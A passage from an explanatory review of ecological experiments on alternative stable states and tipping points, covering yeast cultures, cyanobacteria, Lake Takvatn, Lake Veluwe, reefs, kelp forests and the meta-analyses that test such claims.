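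The driver was daily dilution, in which the team moved a small part of each culture into fresh medium containing 2% sucrose. At a dilution factor of 750, they moved one cell in 750, which has the same effect as killing the other 749. The culture then had to multiply 750-fold, or double about 9.6 times, by the next day to return to its previous density.

The team started cultures at many different densities and followed them for several days. At a factor of 750, cultures below a critical density died out, while denser ones converged on a single high density. No culture stays at the threshold, so the team located it by dividing each day's density by the previous day's and plotting this ratio against the previous day's density. A ratio of 1 means the density is unchanged. As density increases, the ratio rises through 1 at the unstable threshold, then falls back through 1 at the stable state.

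They repeated this at eight dilution factors. At a factor of 250 the cultures always survived, from 500 to 1,600 they were bistable, and at higher factors they always died out. The sparsest cultures must therefore multiply between 250-fold and 500-fold in a day.

A simplified calculation shows why the threshold rises with dilution. Suppose cells double 8.5 times a day until the culture reaches some density c, and 40% faster after that. At a dilution factor D, a culture on the threshold ends each day at a density of

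n = c·(D/362)^3.5

where 362 is the number of cells that one sparse cell produces in a day (2 to the power of 8.5). The exponent is 1.4/0.4. It is large because a thinner culture takes longer to reach density c, which leaves it less time for fast growth.

| Dilution factor | Doublings needed per day | Threshold relative to its value at 750 (simplified model) | Result reported by Dai and colleagues |
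|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8.0 | none | Always survives |
| 500 | 9.0 | 0.24 | Bistable |
| 750 | 9.6 | 1 | Bistable |
| 1,400 | 10.5 | 8.9 | Bistable |
| 1,600 | 10.6 | 14 | Upper end of the bistable range |

In the experiment, the stable density also fell as dilution increased, until it met the threshold at the fold. The fold's exact position is less certain. In a later yeast study, *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, populations were stable at a dilution of 1,400 but died out at 1,600, and a fitted model put the fold near 1,505. *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* reanalysed the original data and used 1,600 as the fold's position.

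#### Which tests the yeast passed

Cultures under the same dilution ended in different states depending on their starting density, so the experiment passed the test for divergence. It also lasted long enough for the population to turn over. Three daily dilutions by a factor of 750 leave only about one in 420 million of the original cells in the culture, so almost all the cells present are descendants.

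It takes more evidence to count extinction as a second stable state, because a sealed flask stays empty after its last cell dies, whatever the conditions. Schröder and colleagues cite Connell and Sousa's requirement that a community which has lost a species should count as stable only if something prevents the species from returning. The sparse yeast cultures meet this requirement, because at a dilution factor of 750 a few cells placed in fresh medium die out, whereas at 250 they would multiply.

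The team also ran a pulse experiment. They let populations settle for four days at dilution factors between 250 and 825, then added 30 grams of salt per litre for one day. Populations at low factors recovered, while those at higher factors died out. The shock could therefore destroy a population at 825, although undisturbed populations persisted at 1,400. The extinctions pass the test for non-recovery. The recovery at 250 is not evidence for or against alternative stable states, because survival is the only stable state there.

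Among replicates that started close to the threshold, chance determined which survived and which died, which also fits the test for random divergence. The team did not run the test for discontinuity, because they used separate cultures for each dilution factor. Their map nevertheless predicts a wide hysteresis loop. After a collapse at a dilution factor above 1,600, a few reintroduced cells could not restart the population until the factor fell to between 500 and 250.

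#### Warning signals with a known fold

Because Dai and colleagues had located the fold, they could check whether warning signals appeared before it. They followed at least 46 replicate populations over five days at each dilution factor. As the fold approached, the standard deviation of density more than doubled, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose more than fourfold. Both began to rise substantially at a dilution factor of around 1,000. Beyond a factor of 1,200, the time over which fluctuations stayed correlated grew from less than two days to more than a week.

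Replicates solve much of the short-record problem from the previous section. Measuring 46 independent populations on a single day gives an estimate of the variance with a relative standard error of about 21%. Matching that precision with one population whose return time is a week would require a record of about 45 weeks.

The team saw no systematic change in another proposed signal, the skewness of the distribution of densities. Some theorists had expected the distribution to become more lopsided near a fold, but the team's simulations suggested that 46 replicates were too few to detect a change, and that skewness in this system should shrink slightly in any case.

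### Cyanobacteria that shade each other

Cyanobacteria are photosynthetic microbes that often dominate lakes. They need light, but too much damages their photosynthetic machinery. Cells in a dense culture shade each other, so the culture can survive light that would kill a sparse one. If some cells die, the others receive more light, which slows their growth, and the culture thins further.

van der Bolt and van Nes (2021), in *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems*, model this feedback in a vessel lit from one side. Cells exposed to light of intensity I grow at a daily rate of

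P(I) = 0.49·I/(0.00178·I² + 0.467·I + 40)

and the culture loses 40% of its biomass per day through flushing and respiration, as a continuous rate of 0.4. Growth peaks at I = 150, measured in micromoles of photons per square metre per second. The light fades exponentially as it passes through the culture, and faster when there are more cells.

In a very sparse culture every cell receives the full light, and P(I) exceeds 0.4 only at light levels between about 62 and 365. Above 365, a culture of only a few cells always dies out. In the model, denser cultures can persist up to about 1,050, where the fold lies. At a light level of 800, for example, the stable biomass is about 21.7 grams per cubic metre and the threshold is about 11.6. After a collapse at 1,050, the light would have to fall below 365 before a few remaining cells could multiply again.

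The model can also tip without reaching its fold. At a light level of 100, the biomass settles at 6.2. The culture thickens and shades itself if the light rises slowly to 800, but it collapses if the light jumps straight to that level, because its biomass is still below the threshold of 11.6. In the simulations, the culture survived when light rose by 50.104 units a day and collapsed at 50.105, so the increase from 100 to 800 has to take at least about two weeks. An experimenter who raised the light too quickly could place the fold at far too low a light level.

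Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, used light to drive a cyanobacterial population to collapse. They repeatedly disturbed it slightly, and over a wide range of conditions it recovered more slowly the closer it was to the critical light level. The autocorrelation of its fluctuations also rose. Chance variation prevented them from predicting when the population would collapse, so they proposed using these signals to rank systems from resilient to fragile.

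On its own, this experiment passes none of the four tests. A population with only one stable state would also decline under strong enough light, and Dai and colleagues object that the experiment did not locate the tipping point directly. A full discontinuity test would also require lowering the light again, which this experiment did not do.

In *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*, Faassen, Veraart and colleagues (2015) raised the light intensity and then lowered it, and found that recovery was delayed when conditions improved. They describe the result as hysteresis between alternative stable states, which would pass the test for discontinuity. But the cells adapted to strong light during the experiment, so the population departed from the predicted path and avoided extinction. The cells were therefore physiologically different on the return sweep, and some of the loop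 could reflect that difference or simple lag. Faassen and colleagues also warn that slow responses can hide which state a system is in. The experiment supports hysteresis, but the width of its loop locates the folds less reliably than the yeast map does.

### Water fleas and extinction without a fold

In 2010 John Drake and Blaine Griffen published an experiment on water fleas in a deteriorating environment. Warning signals appeared before the populations went extinct, but Dai and colleagues argue that the populations probably passed through a *transcritical bifurcation*, in which a surviving population shrinks smoothly to zero and extinction then becomes the stable state. The simplest equation for this is

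dx/dt = x(r − x)

where x is the population density and r is the growth rate per individual when the population is sparse. When r is positive, the population settles at x = r. When r is negative, it dies out. Every value of r apart from zero has exactly one stable state.

The population recovers from small disturbances around its stable state at rate r. If r falls from 1 to 0.1, recovery becomes ten times slower, much as it does before the fold in the cubic equation. But the density also falls by 90%, compared with 37% for the low state of the cubic equation over a similar loss of stability.

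In a closed tank, this extinction can still look irreversible, because the tank stays empty even if conditions improve after the last flea has died. An observer could wrongly conclude that a second stable state is preventing recovery. Adding a few fleas would show whether one exists. In the equation, they multiply whenever r is positive, whereas a few yeast cells at a dilution factor of 750 die out even though a dense population would survive.

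The water-flea experiment passed none of the four tests for alternative stable states. Kéfi and colleagues found in models that warning signals can precede a collapse with or without a fold, and the water-flea and yeast experiments together support this finding in living populations.

### Communities and the order of arrival

For a single population, extinction is an obvious second state. In communities, both states can contain living organisms, and the outcome may depend on which species arrive first. Schröder and colleagues report that James Drake in 1991 and Steven Sait and colleagues in 2000 each found alternative states in laboratory communities assembled from just three species. Both experiments passed the test for divergence. In Sait's experiment, communities with different histories settled into different patterns of fluctuation. Replicates with the same history behaved alike, which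 is evidence against chaos as the cause of the difference, and a mathematical model of the system supported the same conclusion.

In 2003, Philip Warren and colleagues found no alternative states with seven species, although one might expect more species to allow more end states. They used the safer design, which exposes each apparently stable community to every missing species. With n species, there are up to n·2^(n−1) combinations of a community and a possible invader, which is 12 for three species, 448 for seven and over ten million for 20.

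Starting proportions can matter even when every species is present from the beginning. Felpeto and colleagues (2017) grew two phytoplankton species, *Ankistrodesmus falcatus* and *Oscillatoria*, on a limited supply of nitrate. Competition for a single nutrient normally leaves one surviving species. But when one species released chemicals that harmed its competitor, the outcome depended on their relative starting abundances, and the two species could coexist. This too is evidence from divergence, with a mechanistic model to explain it.

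A laboratory experiment can still fall short of the tests. In *Biogeomorphic feedback between plant growth and flooding causes alternative stable states* (2016), researchers grew alfalfa in an artificial water channel and flooded it. Afterwards, patches were either densely vegetated or bare, and the distribution of biomass had two peaks. Varying both the floods and the plants' growth gave the researchers good evidence for the feedback. But two peaks after a flood do not show that either kind of patch would last through a complete turnover, and the paper describes its results as empirical indications.

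### What laboratory results license

Jeff Gore, who led the yeast research, told MIT News that a fold is a reasonable explanation for sudden changes in the wild, but that "it's very hard to prove that this is happening". In the laboratory, his team could keep the dilution factor fixed while dozens of cultures went through many generations. They also knew why dense populations did better, and could check that the measured growth rates were enough to produce the thresholds they saw. Their model fitted the map with parameter values close to those from separate growth measurements.

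One objection to these demonstrations is that experimenters build the systems to be bistable. Dai and colleagues chose yeast in sucrose because cooperative feeding would produce an Allee effect. Schröder and colleagues add that many laboratory communities are artificial combinations of species, and that steady conditions may preserve states that natural variation would erase. This could help explain why 10 of 12 conclusive laboratory experiments found alternative stable states, compared with 3 of 9 in the field. Schröder and colleagues doubt that differences in timescale explain the gap, since similar numbers of laboratory and field experiments were conclusive. The practical difficulty of field experiments may also contribute to the gap.

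The objection is correct about prevalence, since a high success rate among systems chosen for their strong feedbacks provides little evidence of how many lakes or forests have two stable states. The objection is much weaker against the method, because choosing a system with a likely threshold lets experimenters check whether their procedure finds it, much as a chemist tests an instrument on a sample of known composition. The yeast experiment also shows that living populations can have a threshold and fold of the kind that appears in the equations.

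A method that works on yeast can fail in a natural system that is disturbed too often. Schröder and colleagues point out that a system may never reach any of its stable states if disturbances arrive more often than once per turnover. Yeast needs only a few undisturbed days, while a mussel bed could need decades.

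## Field experiments in lakes, reefs, kelp forests and rocky shores

Field experiments can take decades to produce a result, and researchers often have only one lake to work with. In northern Norway, researchers removed hundreds of thousands of fish from Lake Takvatn in the 1980s and have monitored it since.

### Lake Takvatn

Brown trout were the only fish in Takvatn, which covers about 15 square kilometres, until people depleted them by fishing and introduced Arctic char in 1930. Trout eat char, but the trout remained scarce even after the fishing stopped. By 1980 the lake was crowded with small, slow-growing char. *Climate warming accelerates somatic growth of an Arctic fish species* (Kotowych, Smalås and colleagues, 2023) reports that before the experiment, researchers caught 17.5 char and 0.1 trout per 100 square metres of net per night.

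Persson, Amundsen and colleagues (2013), in *Density-dependent interactions in an Arctic char*, trace the problem to crowding among the char. The char compete with each other for food, so they grow slowly and produce few young, and trout find few char small enough to swallow. Where trout are common, they thin out the char. The surviving char eat better and produce more young, which feed more trout.

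From 1984 to 1989, researchers trapped and removed 666,000 char weighing 31 tonnes. They removed another 25,000 over the next two years and then stopped. By 1989, char density had fallen below 30% of its original level. Trout began to increase in 1990, and their density stayed roughly constant from 1992 to 2006. The original report, *Culling prey promotes predator recovery* (2007), presents this as an experimental demonstration of an alternative stable state in a large natural system. Indrebø (2023), in *Long-Term Effects on Somatic Growth, Life History Traits and Population Biology*, found that the char population had kept its new mix of ages and sizes for more than three decades.

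This is close to an ideal non-recovery test, because the experimenters pushed the system, stopped, and watched it for several generations of fish. They could also compare it with a nearby lake that had no cull. Scientific American's *It Sounds Fishy, but Cull the Prey and Its Predator Will Thrive* reports that trout increased 30-fold in Takvatn but did not recover in the other lake. Some evidence suggests that the crowded state was stable too. *Restoring predator numbers by culling their prey* (Yong, 2009) reports that trout failed to flourish when people reintroduced them before the cull. This evidence is weaker, since a small group of introduced fish can die out by chance.

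Nobody has removed the trout to test whether the crowded char population would return. The lake's history offers only partial evidence. Fishing reduced the trout, and their numbers stayed low after it ended, but the lake had no char when the fishing began, so the shift before 1980 involved a new species as well as a lasting change in trout numbers.

The environment has also changed. Scientific American reported that temperature stayed constant during the original study, which ran until 2005. Kotowych and colleagues later reconstructed the lake's autumn temperature from weather records and found that it rose 0.46 °C per decade between 1986 and 2016. Young char grew faster in warmer years, although Indrebø found no clear effect of temperature on growth. A shorter winter could also favour trout over char. *Impacts of climate and reduced ice cover on trophic structure* (Pilotto, Myrvold and colleagues,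 2026) cites an earlier finding that longer ice cover reduced the biomass of trout in Norwegian lakes, but only where char were also present. In Atnsjøen, the lake studied in that paper, the average ice season shortened from 192 days in 1994–1998 to 176 in 2018–2022.

Warming is a poor explanation for the original shift in Takvatn, because trout increased within a few years of the cull and the nearby lake did not change in the same way. It matters more for the later decades, because if the lake is now too warm for the crowded char state, trout would stay common even with only one stable state. So the first 15 years after the cull are better evidence of bistability than the years since.

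Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. Persson and colleagues found that char grew more slowly when char were dense, and that trout density did not help explain char growth. They concluded that predation was enough to explain the pattern without competition between the species. Large trout were in better condition when small char were plentiful, as the proposed feedback loop predicts, but the significance of this result depended on two data points. Prati, Henriksen and colleagues (2021) found in *The effect of inter‐ and intraspecific competition* that char ate more zooplankton as trout increased, and attributed this to growing competition. The feedback is therefore less certain than the persistence of the new state.

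A similar cull in another lake did not produce a lasting shift. *Long-term ecological studies in northern lakes* (Amundsen, Primicerio and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers removed 153 tonnes of whitefish from the 25 square kilometres of Lake Stuorajavri, in two rounds two decades apart. That is about 61 kilograms per hectare, compared with 23 in Takvatn. The remaining whitefish grew faster, as the char had, but the fish community returned to its earlier condition. The lakes have different fish, so this does not overturn the Takvatn result, but it does mean that a manager with an overcrowded lake cannot assume a large enough cull will have a permanent effect.

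### Lake Veluwe

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands has a record of both the loss of a state and its return, which Takvatn lacks. Land reclamation created the lake in 1957. It covers about 30 square kilometres, averages 1.5 metres deep, and at first had clear water over meadows of stoneworts, large algae that grow on the bottom like plants. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007), in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, tracked the lake as sewage and farm runoff added nutrients to the water.

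The stoneworts disappeared around 1970, when the summer phosphorus concentration was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and blooms of cyanobacteria replaced them. In 1979 managers cut the phosphorus load from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1, and began flushing the lake each winter with cleaner water. Phosphorus and chlorophyll soon fell to around a quarter of their peak levels. But the water stayed murky, and stoneworts did not return until around 1990, when phosphorus was below 0.10 milligrams per litre.

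Stoneworts were lost at twice the phosphorus concentration at which they returned, which looks like hysteresis, but the concentration at which they were lost is uncertain. Direct measurements of phosphorus and stoneworts began only in 1969. Ibelings and colleagues estimated a phosphorus concentration of 0.17 for 1967 from another measure of water quality, and estimated early stonewort cover from the number of birds that fed on the plants. By these estimates, stoneworts covered 60% of the lake in the early 1960s but only 10% in 1967 and 1968, so much of the decline may have come before phosphorus reached 0.20. The return is better documented, and even 0.17 is well above the concentration at which the plants came back.

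The delay was caused by fine mud that had built up after the plants disappeared. Wind and bream, a bottom-feeding fish, kept stirring the mud into the water, where it blocked light even after most of the algae had gone. Phosphorus stored in the sediment, which slows recovery in many lakes, mattered little in Veluwe.

This could be a feedback that maintains the murky state, because plants would hold the mud down if they had enough light to grow. It could also be a slow variable that delays recovery in a lake with only one stable state. People intervened again, so we cannot tell from the data which explanation is right. Between 1993 and 1998, commercial fishing removed about 30 kilograms of bream per hectare each year. Stoneworts then spread into deeper water, zebra mussels returned and filtered out algae, and the whole lake was clear by 1996. Ibelings and colleagues say they cannot be sure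 how the recovery would have gone without the fishing.

High nitrogen may also have delayed the return of Veluwe's plants. In a survey of shallow Danish lakes, plants were abundant only where nitrogen was below 2 milligrams per litre, whatever the phosphorus level. Veluwe had more than 6 in 1977 and usually still had more than 2 while its plants were returning. The stoneworts spread fastest in 1996 and 1997, when nitrogen was around 1.2. If nitrogen was holding the plants back, the gap on the phosphorus axis would be misleading, because phosphorus would have returned to its old value while nitrogen had not.

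For several years, clear water over the stonewort beds lay next to murky water in the deeper parts of the lake, with a sharp border between them. After a storm, the water over the stonewort soon cleared again. Ibelings and colleagues take this as further support for alternative stable states. The support is limited because the two areas did not have the same environment, since more light reaches the bottom in shallow water.

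The murky state lasted for many generations of algae but far fewer generations of long-lived fish such as bream. The later clear state also survived a disturbance. Dredging and record rainfall clouded the water in 2002, and it cleared again from 2003. But phosphorus was then so low that clear water might have been the only stable state.

A better test would be whether the lake stays clear if phosphorus rises again. Ibelings and colleagues cite a forecast that the clear state could withstand 0.10 to 0.15 milligrams per litre if managers look after the stoneworts, mussels and fish. The lake stayed murky at those levels during its recovery, so if it now stayed clear at them for long enough, with similar nitrogen and no further fish removal, it would have shown both states under much the same conditions.

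### Coral reefs

On coral reefs, the proposed alternative states are a reef covered in coral and one covered in large seaweeds. Grazing fish and urchins keep seaweed short, which leaves room for young corals. Where coral covers most of the bottom, grazers have less area to clear and graze it more thoroughly. When coral dies, the same number of grazers must cover more ground, and seaweeds can grow faster than they are eaten and smother more coral.

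In 2007 Peter Mumby and colleagues turned this into a model. Let C be the share of the reef covered by coral, M the share covered by large seaweeds, and T the share covered by short algal turf, so that the three add up to 1:

dM/dt = 0.1·M·C − g·M/(M + T) + 0.8·M·T

dC/dt = T·C − 0.44·C − 0.1·M·C

The driver is the grazing rate, g. Seaweeds grow over coral at a rate of 0.1 and over turf at a rate of 0.8. Coral grows over turf at a rate of 1 and dies at a rate of 0.44. Dividing g by M + T spreads the grazing over the area without coral.

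Without seaweed, coral cover settles at 56% of the reef, where T = 0.44. A trace of seaweed then grows at a rate of 0.056 + 0.352 − g/0.44, so it dies out if g is above 0.18. Without coral, seaweed covers a share of 1 − g/0.8, and a trace of coral dies out if g is below 0.39. Both states are therefore stable when g is between 0.18 and 0.39.

| Grazing rate g | Coral cover in the coral state | Seaweed cover in the seaweed state | Unstable mixture on the threshold |
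|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | not stable | 88% | none |
| 0.2 | 56% | 75% | 51% coral, 5% seaweed |
| 0.3 | 56% | 63% | 25% coral, 28% seaweed |
| 0.4 | 56% | not stable | none |

At a grazing rate of 0.2, a storm that kills a little coral and lets some seaweed in can tip the reef into a seaweed-dominated state. At 0.3, the reef can recover from a much larger loss of coral. Coral cover in the undisturbed coral state is the same in both cases, so a survey of healthy reefs would not reveal the difference.

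Critics questioned whether real reefs behave this way. In 2009, John Bruno and colleagues analysed surveys of 1,851 reefs from 1996 to 2006 and found that seaweed covered more than half the bottom on only 4% of them. In 2010, Steve Dudgeon and colleagues argued that the evidence better fitted a phase shift, in which a reef has a single stable state that moves as conditions change. According to Paige and colleagues, Mumby and colleagues replied that experimental proof is difficult because reefs change slowly and experience complicated disturbances.

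Seaweed dominates few reefs, which undermines the claim that reefs around the world have already tipped. But such reefs could be rare even if a second stable state is possible, because grazing may be too strong to allow that state on most reefs, or the reefs may not yet have reached equilibrium. A direct test has to compare reefs with and without established seaweed at the same level of grazing.

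Russell Schmitt and colleagues reported such a test in 2019 from Moorea, an island in French Polynesia. Their field experiments showed hysteresis, because established seaweed persisted at levels of grazing that would have prevented new seaweed from taking hold. Natural grazing was within the range where both outcomes were possible in the lagoon but not on the outer reef, where seaweed was not an alternative stable state.

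This is much stronger evidence than a survey because the experimenters examined both directions of change. The results also differed between two habitats on the same island, which helps explain how ecologists studying different reefs could disagree. The main weakness is the experiment's duration, because many corals live for decades. An experiment on seaweed can establish that a stand resists grazing without showing that it would exclude coral for a full turnover.

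### Kelp forests and urchin barrens

Sea urchins can graze a kelp forest down to bare rock and then survive there for years on very little food. Young kelp plants are easy to eat, so it can take fewer urchins to stop a new forest from growing than to destroy a mature one. A forest should therefore collapse at a higher urchin density than the density at which it can return.

Karen Filbee-Dexter and Robert Scheibling reviewed evidence for such thresholds in 2014. The next year, Scott Ling and colleagues combined 10,901 survey plots from 13 reef systems with 57 field manipulations. They found that the urchin biomass needed to destroy a kelp forest was about ten times the level at which the kelp could recover. For example, if a forest collapses at one kilogram of urchins per square metre, divers should not expect it to return until they have reduced the urchins to about 100 grams per square metre.

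These studies include the return path, which the Takvatn experiment lacks. Pooling data from different reefs makes the size of the gap between collapse and recovery less certain, because the two may have happened on reefs with different waves, temperatures or supplies of young kelp. The manipulations help because they change urchin numbers while leaving most other conditions at a site alone.

But urchin density is a driver only over short periods, because urchins breed, starve and get eaten, and the amount of kelp affects how well they feed. An experiment that holds urchins at a fixed density can show that kelp has two stable states at that density, but not whether kelp, urchins and their predators together have two. To test that, experimenters would have to remove urchins once and then let their numbers change freely. If larvae from elsewhere rebuild the urchin population and the kelp disappears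 again, the recovered forest was not a stable state of the wider system.

The loss of a predator can also keep conditions from returning to their old values, as when sunflower stars disappeared from the coast hit by a marine heatwave. Even accurate estimates of both urchin thresholds would not show whether the barren there can persist once the stars return.

### Rockweed and mussels in Maine

On sheltered shores in Maine, mussel beds grow near stands of rockweed, a group of tough brown seaweeds. Winter ice sometimes scrapes patches of rock bare. Petraitis and colleagues tested whether such scraping could turn a stand of one rockweed, knotted wrack, into a mussel bed.

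The researchers chose 12 sites in four bays on Swan's Island. At each site they left one plot untouched and cleared four circles measuring 1, 2, 4 and 8 metres across. They scraped the circles in the summer of 1996 and again in February 1997, then left them alone. In 2005 they classified the 55 plots that had complete data, using a rule they had derived from 52 natural sites.

| Plots | Knotted wrack or mixed rockweeds | Bladderwrack, another rockweed | Mussel bed |
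|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, or cleared to 1 metre (23 plots) | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Cleared to 2 metres or more (32 plots) | 1 | 19 | 12 |

All the untouched plots kept their original community, while 31 of the 32 larger clearings changed. Chance cannot plausibly explain this difference. An experimenter who had cleared only one-metre circles would have concluded that the shore almost always recovers. Clearing size matters because barnacles, mussels and bladderwrack settle more successfully away from the surrounding canopy.

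Mussel beds formed in the experiment even though the team used no cages to keep predators out. This result answered an objection from ecologists who thought that predators confined mussels to shores with stronger water movement, and that mussels could persist on sheltered shores only if something kept predators away.

It is less clear whether the plots had the same environment. All 12 new mussel beds were in north-facing bays, while 14 of the 19 bladderwrack plots were in south-facing bays. The team found no consistent difference between the bays in predators or the arrival of young mussels, but bladderwrack covered 14.7% of the shore around the plots in south-facing bays, compared with 2.9% in north-facing bays. Bladderwrack spreads only a few metres, so it may simply have arrived first in the south-facing bays. The better evidence for two outcomes under similar conditions comes from the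 north-facing bays, where 12 large clearings became mussel beds and five became bladderwrack stands.

The experiment does not meet the strict turnover standard. Its nine years exceeded the average generation time of the species on the plots, which the team put at 5.5 years, but a mussel bed probably lasts for tens of years and a stand of knotted wrack for hundreds. The team argued that turnover is not the best measure, because species in a slow stage of regrowth can also replace themselves for a while. They relied on other evidence: the plots resembled established natural communities, rockweed partly recovered after severe ice in the winter of 2002–2003, and knotted wrack showed no sign of returning to most large clearings. These checks are sensible, but a long transient could produce the same results.

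Petraitis and colleagues also suggested that knotted wrack might be a relic of conditions before the common periwinkle, a grazing snail, reached the region in 1858. Where the snail is present, fewer than one in a thousand young wrack plants survive their first year. Old stands could persist because the adults live so long, even if new stands can barely form. Knotted wrack would then have failed to return because conditions changed more than a century earlier. This would not explain why some clearings became mussel beds and others bladderwrack. The change from mussel bed to rockweed also remains untested, because the team did not scrape any mussel beds to see whether it would happen.

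### Relapses and drifting conditions

More evidence comes from the many lakes where managers have removed fish to clear murky water, a method known as *biomanipulation*. The water often turns murky again. Lake Zwemlust in the Netherlands, for example, stayed clear for about seven years after its fish were removed, despite very high nutrient levels. This fits the relapse within 5 to 10 years that Davidson and colleagues describe for lakes that remain rich in nutrients.

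Seven years of clear water spans many generations of algae and water fleas but can be too short for the fish to replace themselves. The lake may be passing slowly through the ghost of a clear state, which is not itself stable. Or clear water may be a true second stable state that lasts until a storm or a new influx of fish disrupts it. To distinguish the two, managers need to record whether the fish increased from a few survivors during an otherwise quiet period. If they did, clear water was not stable under those conditions.

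Some lakes switch back without any new disturbance. Alderfen Broad in England and Lake Botshol in the Netherlands have alternated between clear water with plants and murky water about every seven years. Models suggest that dead plants can accumulate on the bottom until their decay uses up the oxygen there, which releases phosphorus from the sediment and feeds algae. Once the murky lake has lost enough phosphorus, plants return. A manager who happened to remove fish early in a clear phase could mistake this cycle for a successful treatment followed by a relapse.

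After fish are removed, a very nutrient-rich lake should become murky again and a nutrient-poor lake should stay clear, whether lakes with intermediate nutrient levels have two stable states or just respond steeply but reversibly to nutrients. Zwemlust's relapse and Veluwe's lasting recovery at low phosphorus are therefore weak evidence on whether either lake was ever bistable. A more informative test is to remove fish from some lakes with intermediate nutrient levels and leave similar lakes untreated.

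Such comparisons also need more than one treated lake and more than one untreated lake. If one of two lakes was going to change anyway, random assignment would give it the treatment half the time. Coincidence is less likely if the change begins soon after the treatment, but a cold winter or a new species can arrive at the same time. Records without any planned treatment are even harder to interpret. Hargeby, Blindow and Andersson (2007), in *Long-term patterns of shifts between clear and turbid states*, describe two Swedish lakes that shifted repeatedly between clear and murky water over a century, and note that the causes are often hard to identify afterwards.

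In Sparkling Lake, Wisconsin, a second intervention made the result of a removal experiment hard to interpret. From 2001, researchers trapped invasive rusty crayfish there for eight years, and catches fell by more than 95%. According to *Nine Lessons about Aquatic Invasive Species from the North Temperate Lakes* (2024), crayfish remained scarce for nearly 15 years after the trapping ended. But managers had also limited the catch of fish that eat crayfish. If that limit stayed in place, it was a press that continued after the pulse of trapping, and it alone might have kept the crayfish scarce. Models fitted to the record could not distinguish alternative stable states from a simple threshold response.

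*Effects of fish stocking and removal on plankton communities and trophic status* (2026) describes a more recent removal, from a lake in the Tatra Mountains of Poland. After researchers removed some of the lake's introduced fish between 2021 and 2023, visibility into the water rose from 7 to 17 metres. In a neighbouring lake where fish remained abundant, the water became less clear. Large water fleas have not returned to the treated lake, and the paper attributes the clearer water mainly to fish releasing less phosphorus. That explanation does not require a second stable state, and the remaining fish have had only a few years to multiply.

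## How often ecological claims survive testing

Few claims about tipping points rest on an experiment like the one in Lake Takvatn. According to Hastings and colleagues, researchers published about 360 papers on tipping points in 2015 and about 500 in 2020. But Schröder and colleagues found only 35 experimental tests of alternative stable states when they searched the ecological literature up to 2004.

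### The 35 experiments

The reviewers searched two databases, checked an online collection of reported thresholds, and followed up citations. They also included experiments that were not intended to look for alternative stable states, provided the design matched one of the four conclusive tests. They counted an experiment as positive if it met the turnover criterion, negative if the system recovered or the copies converged first, and inconclusive if it ended too early or had a serious flaw.

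| Experiments | Positive | Negative | Inconclusive | Positive share of conclusive tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 2 | 4 | 83% |
| Field | 3 | 6 | 10 | 33% |
| All | 13 | 8 | 14 | 62% |
| *By habitat:* freshwater | 8 | 4 | 7 | 67% |
| Land | 5 | 1 | 4 | 83% |
| Sea | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0% |

Seven of the 13 positive results were unambiguous. The other six had minor flaws, but the reviewers kept them because other studies of the same systems supported them and most of the experiments had lasted several turnovers. One of the three positive field results came from a mesocosm, an outdoor enclosure that is easier to control than a natural pond.

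The samples are small, especially for the field, where three of nine experiments were positive. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying field rate runs from about 12% to 65%. The gap between laboratory and field results is harder to attribute to chance. If the 13 positive and 8 negative results were randomly assigned to the 12 laboratory and 9 field experiments, a gap this large would appear only about 3% of the time.

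### Why field experiments passed less often

Timescale may explain more of the gap between laboratory and field results than Schröder and colleagues thought. A quarter of the laboratory experiments were inconclusive, compared with just over half of the field experiments.

The conclusive field experiments also tested for non-recovery more often than the conclusive laboratory experiments did (seven of nine, compared with one of 12). In a slow system, this test can give a negative result within a few years, but a positive result requires a full turnover, and many experiments end before then.

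In a hypothetical example, ecologists disturb 20 natural systems, half of which have a second stable state. Among those ten, three experiments run for a full turnover and count as positive. Among the other ten, six systems recover during observation and count as negative. The remaining 11 experiments are inconclusive. These counts nearly match the field results in the table, so a pass rate of one-third among conclusive tests is compatible with a true rate of one-half.

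The choice of organisms may also affect the results. Experiments on insects gave four positive results and no negative ones, while those on vertebrates gave one negative result and two inconclusive ones. Small, short-lived organisms might really be more prone to alternative stable states, but Schröder and colleagues saw no reason why a long life should prevent them. Experiments on plants, some of which are long-lived, gave three positive and three negative results.

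### Claims about fresh water

In *Regime shifts, thresholds and multiple stable states in freshwater ecosystems*, Capon, Lynch and colleagues (2015) started from published claims instead of experiments. They searched for papers with terms such as "regime shift", "threshold" and "abrupt" in the title, so their sample favoured papers that reported sudden change. They excluded models, laboratory studies and records from sediment cores.

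| Step | Papers |
|---|---|
| Found in the search | 135 |
| Claimed evidence of a sudden change or a shift between states | 50 |
| Did not rely on comparing different sites or on short experiments, and presented enough data | 27 |
| Claimed a non-linear change | 19 |
| *Of these 19:* considered feedbacks that might maintain the states | 11 |
| Described possible hysteresis | 10 |
| Followed a temporary pressure and kept observing after it ended | 5 |
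| Described irreversible change | 2 |

The drop from 19 to five matters most because, in the other 14 papers, the pressure that had caused the change was still there when the observations ended, so a system with only one stable state could have behaved the same way. By contrast, one study of the Arkansas River in Colorado followed the recovery of bottom-dwelling invertebrates after a clean-up of zinc pollution, but had no record of their decline.

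Capon and colleagues found very few cases with even marginal support for alternative stable states. The best evidence came from shallow lakes, but the clear and murky states usually occurred at different nutrient levels, and many did not last. In one study in western Canada, for example, most lakes switched often between the two states, usually from one year to the next, because harsh winters kept resetting them.

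These counts depend on judgement. Capon and colleagues classified the fish cull in Lake Takvatn as a press, although the researchers there had stopped removing fish by the early 1990s. Classifying it as a pulse would probably raise the count from five to six. Capon and colleagues also counted papers rather than ecosystems, so Lake Apopka appears twice, in two papers with conflicting conclusions.

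Reviewers of marine studies have also reached different conclusions. Capon and colleagues report that a 2004 review by Petraitis and Dudgeon accepted kelp forests and barrens as alternative stable states under Peterson's criteria. A year later, Schröder and colleagues, who required a full turnover in an experiment, found no marine case that qualified. In 2011, Spencer and colleagues analysed more than 300 marine biological records and concluded that the apparent regime shifts were artefacts of gradual trends.

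### Thresholds across 4,601 results

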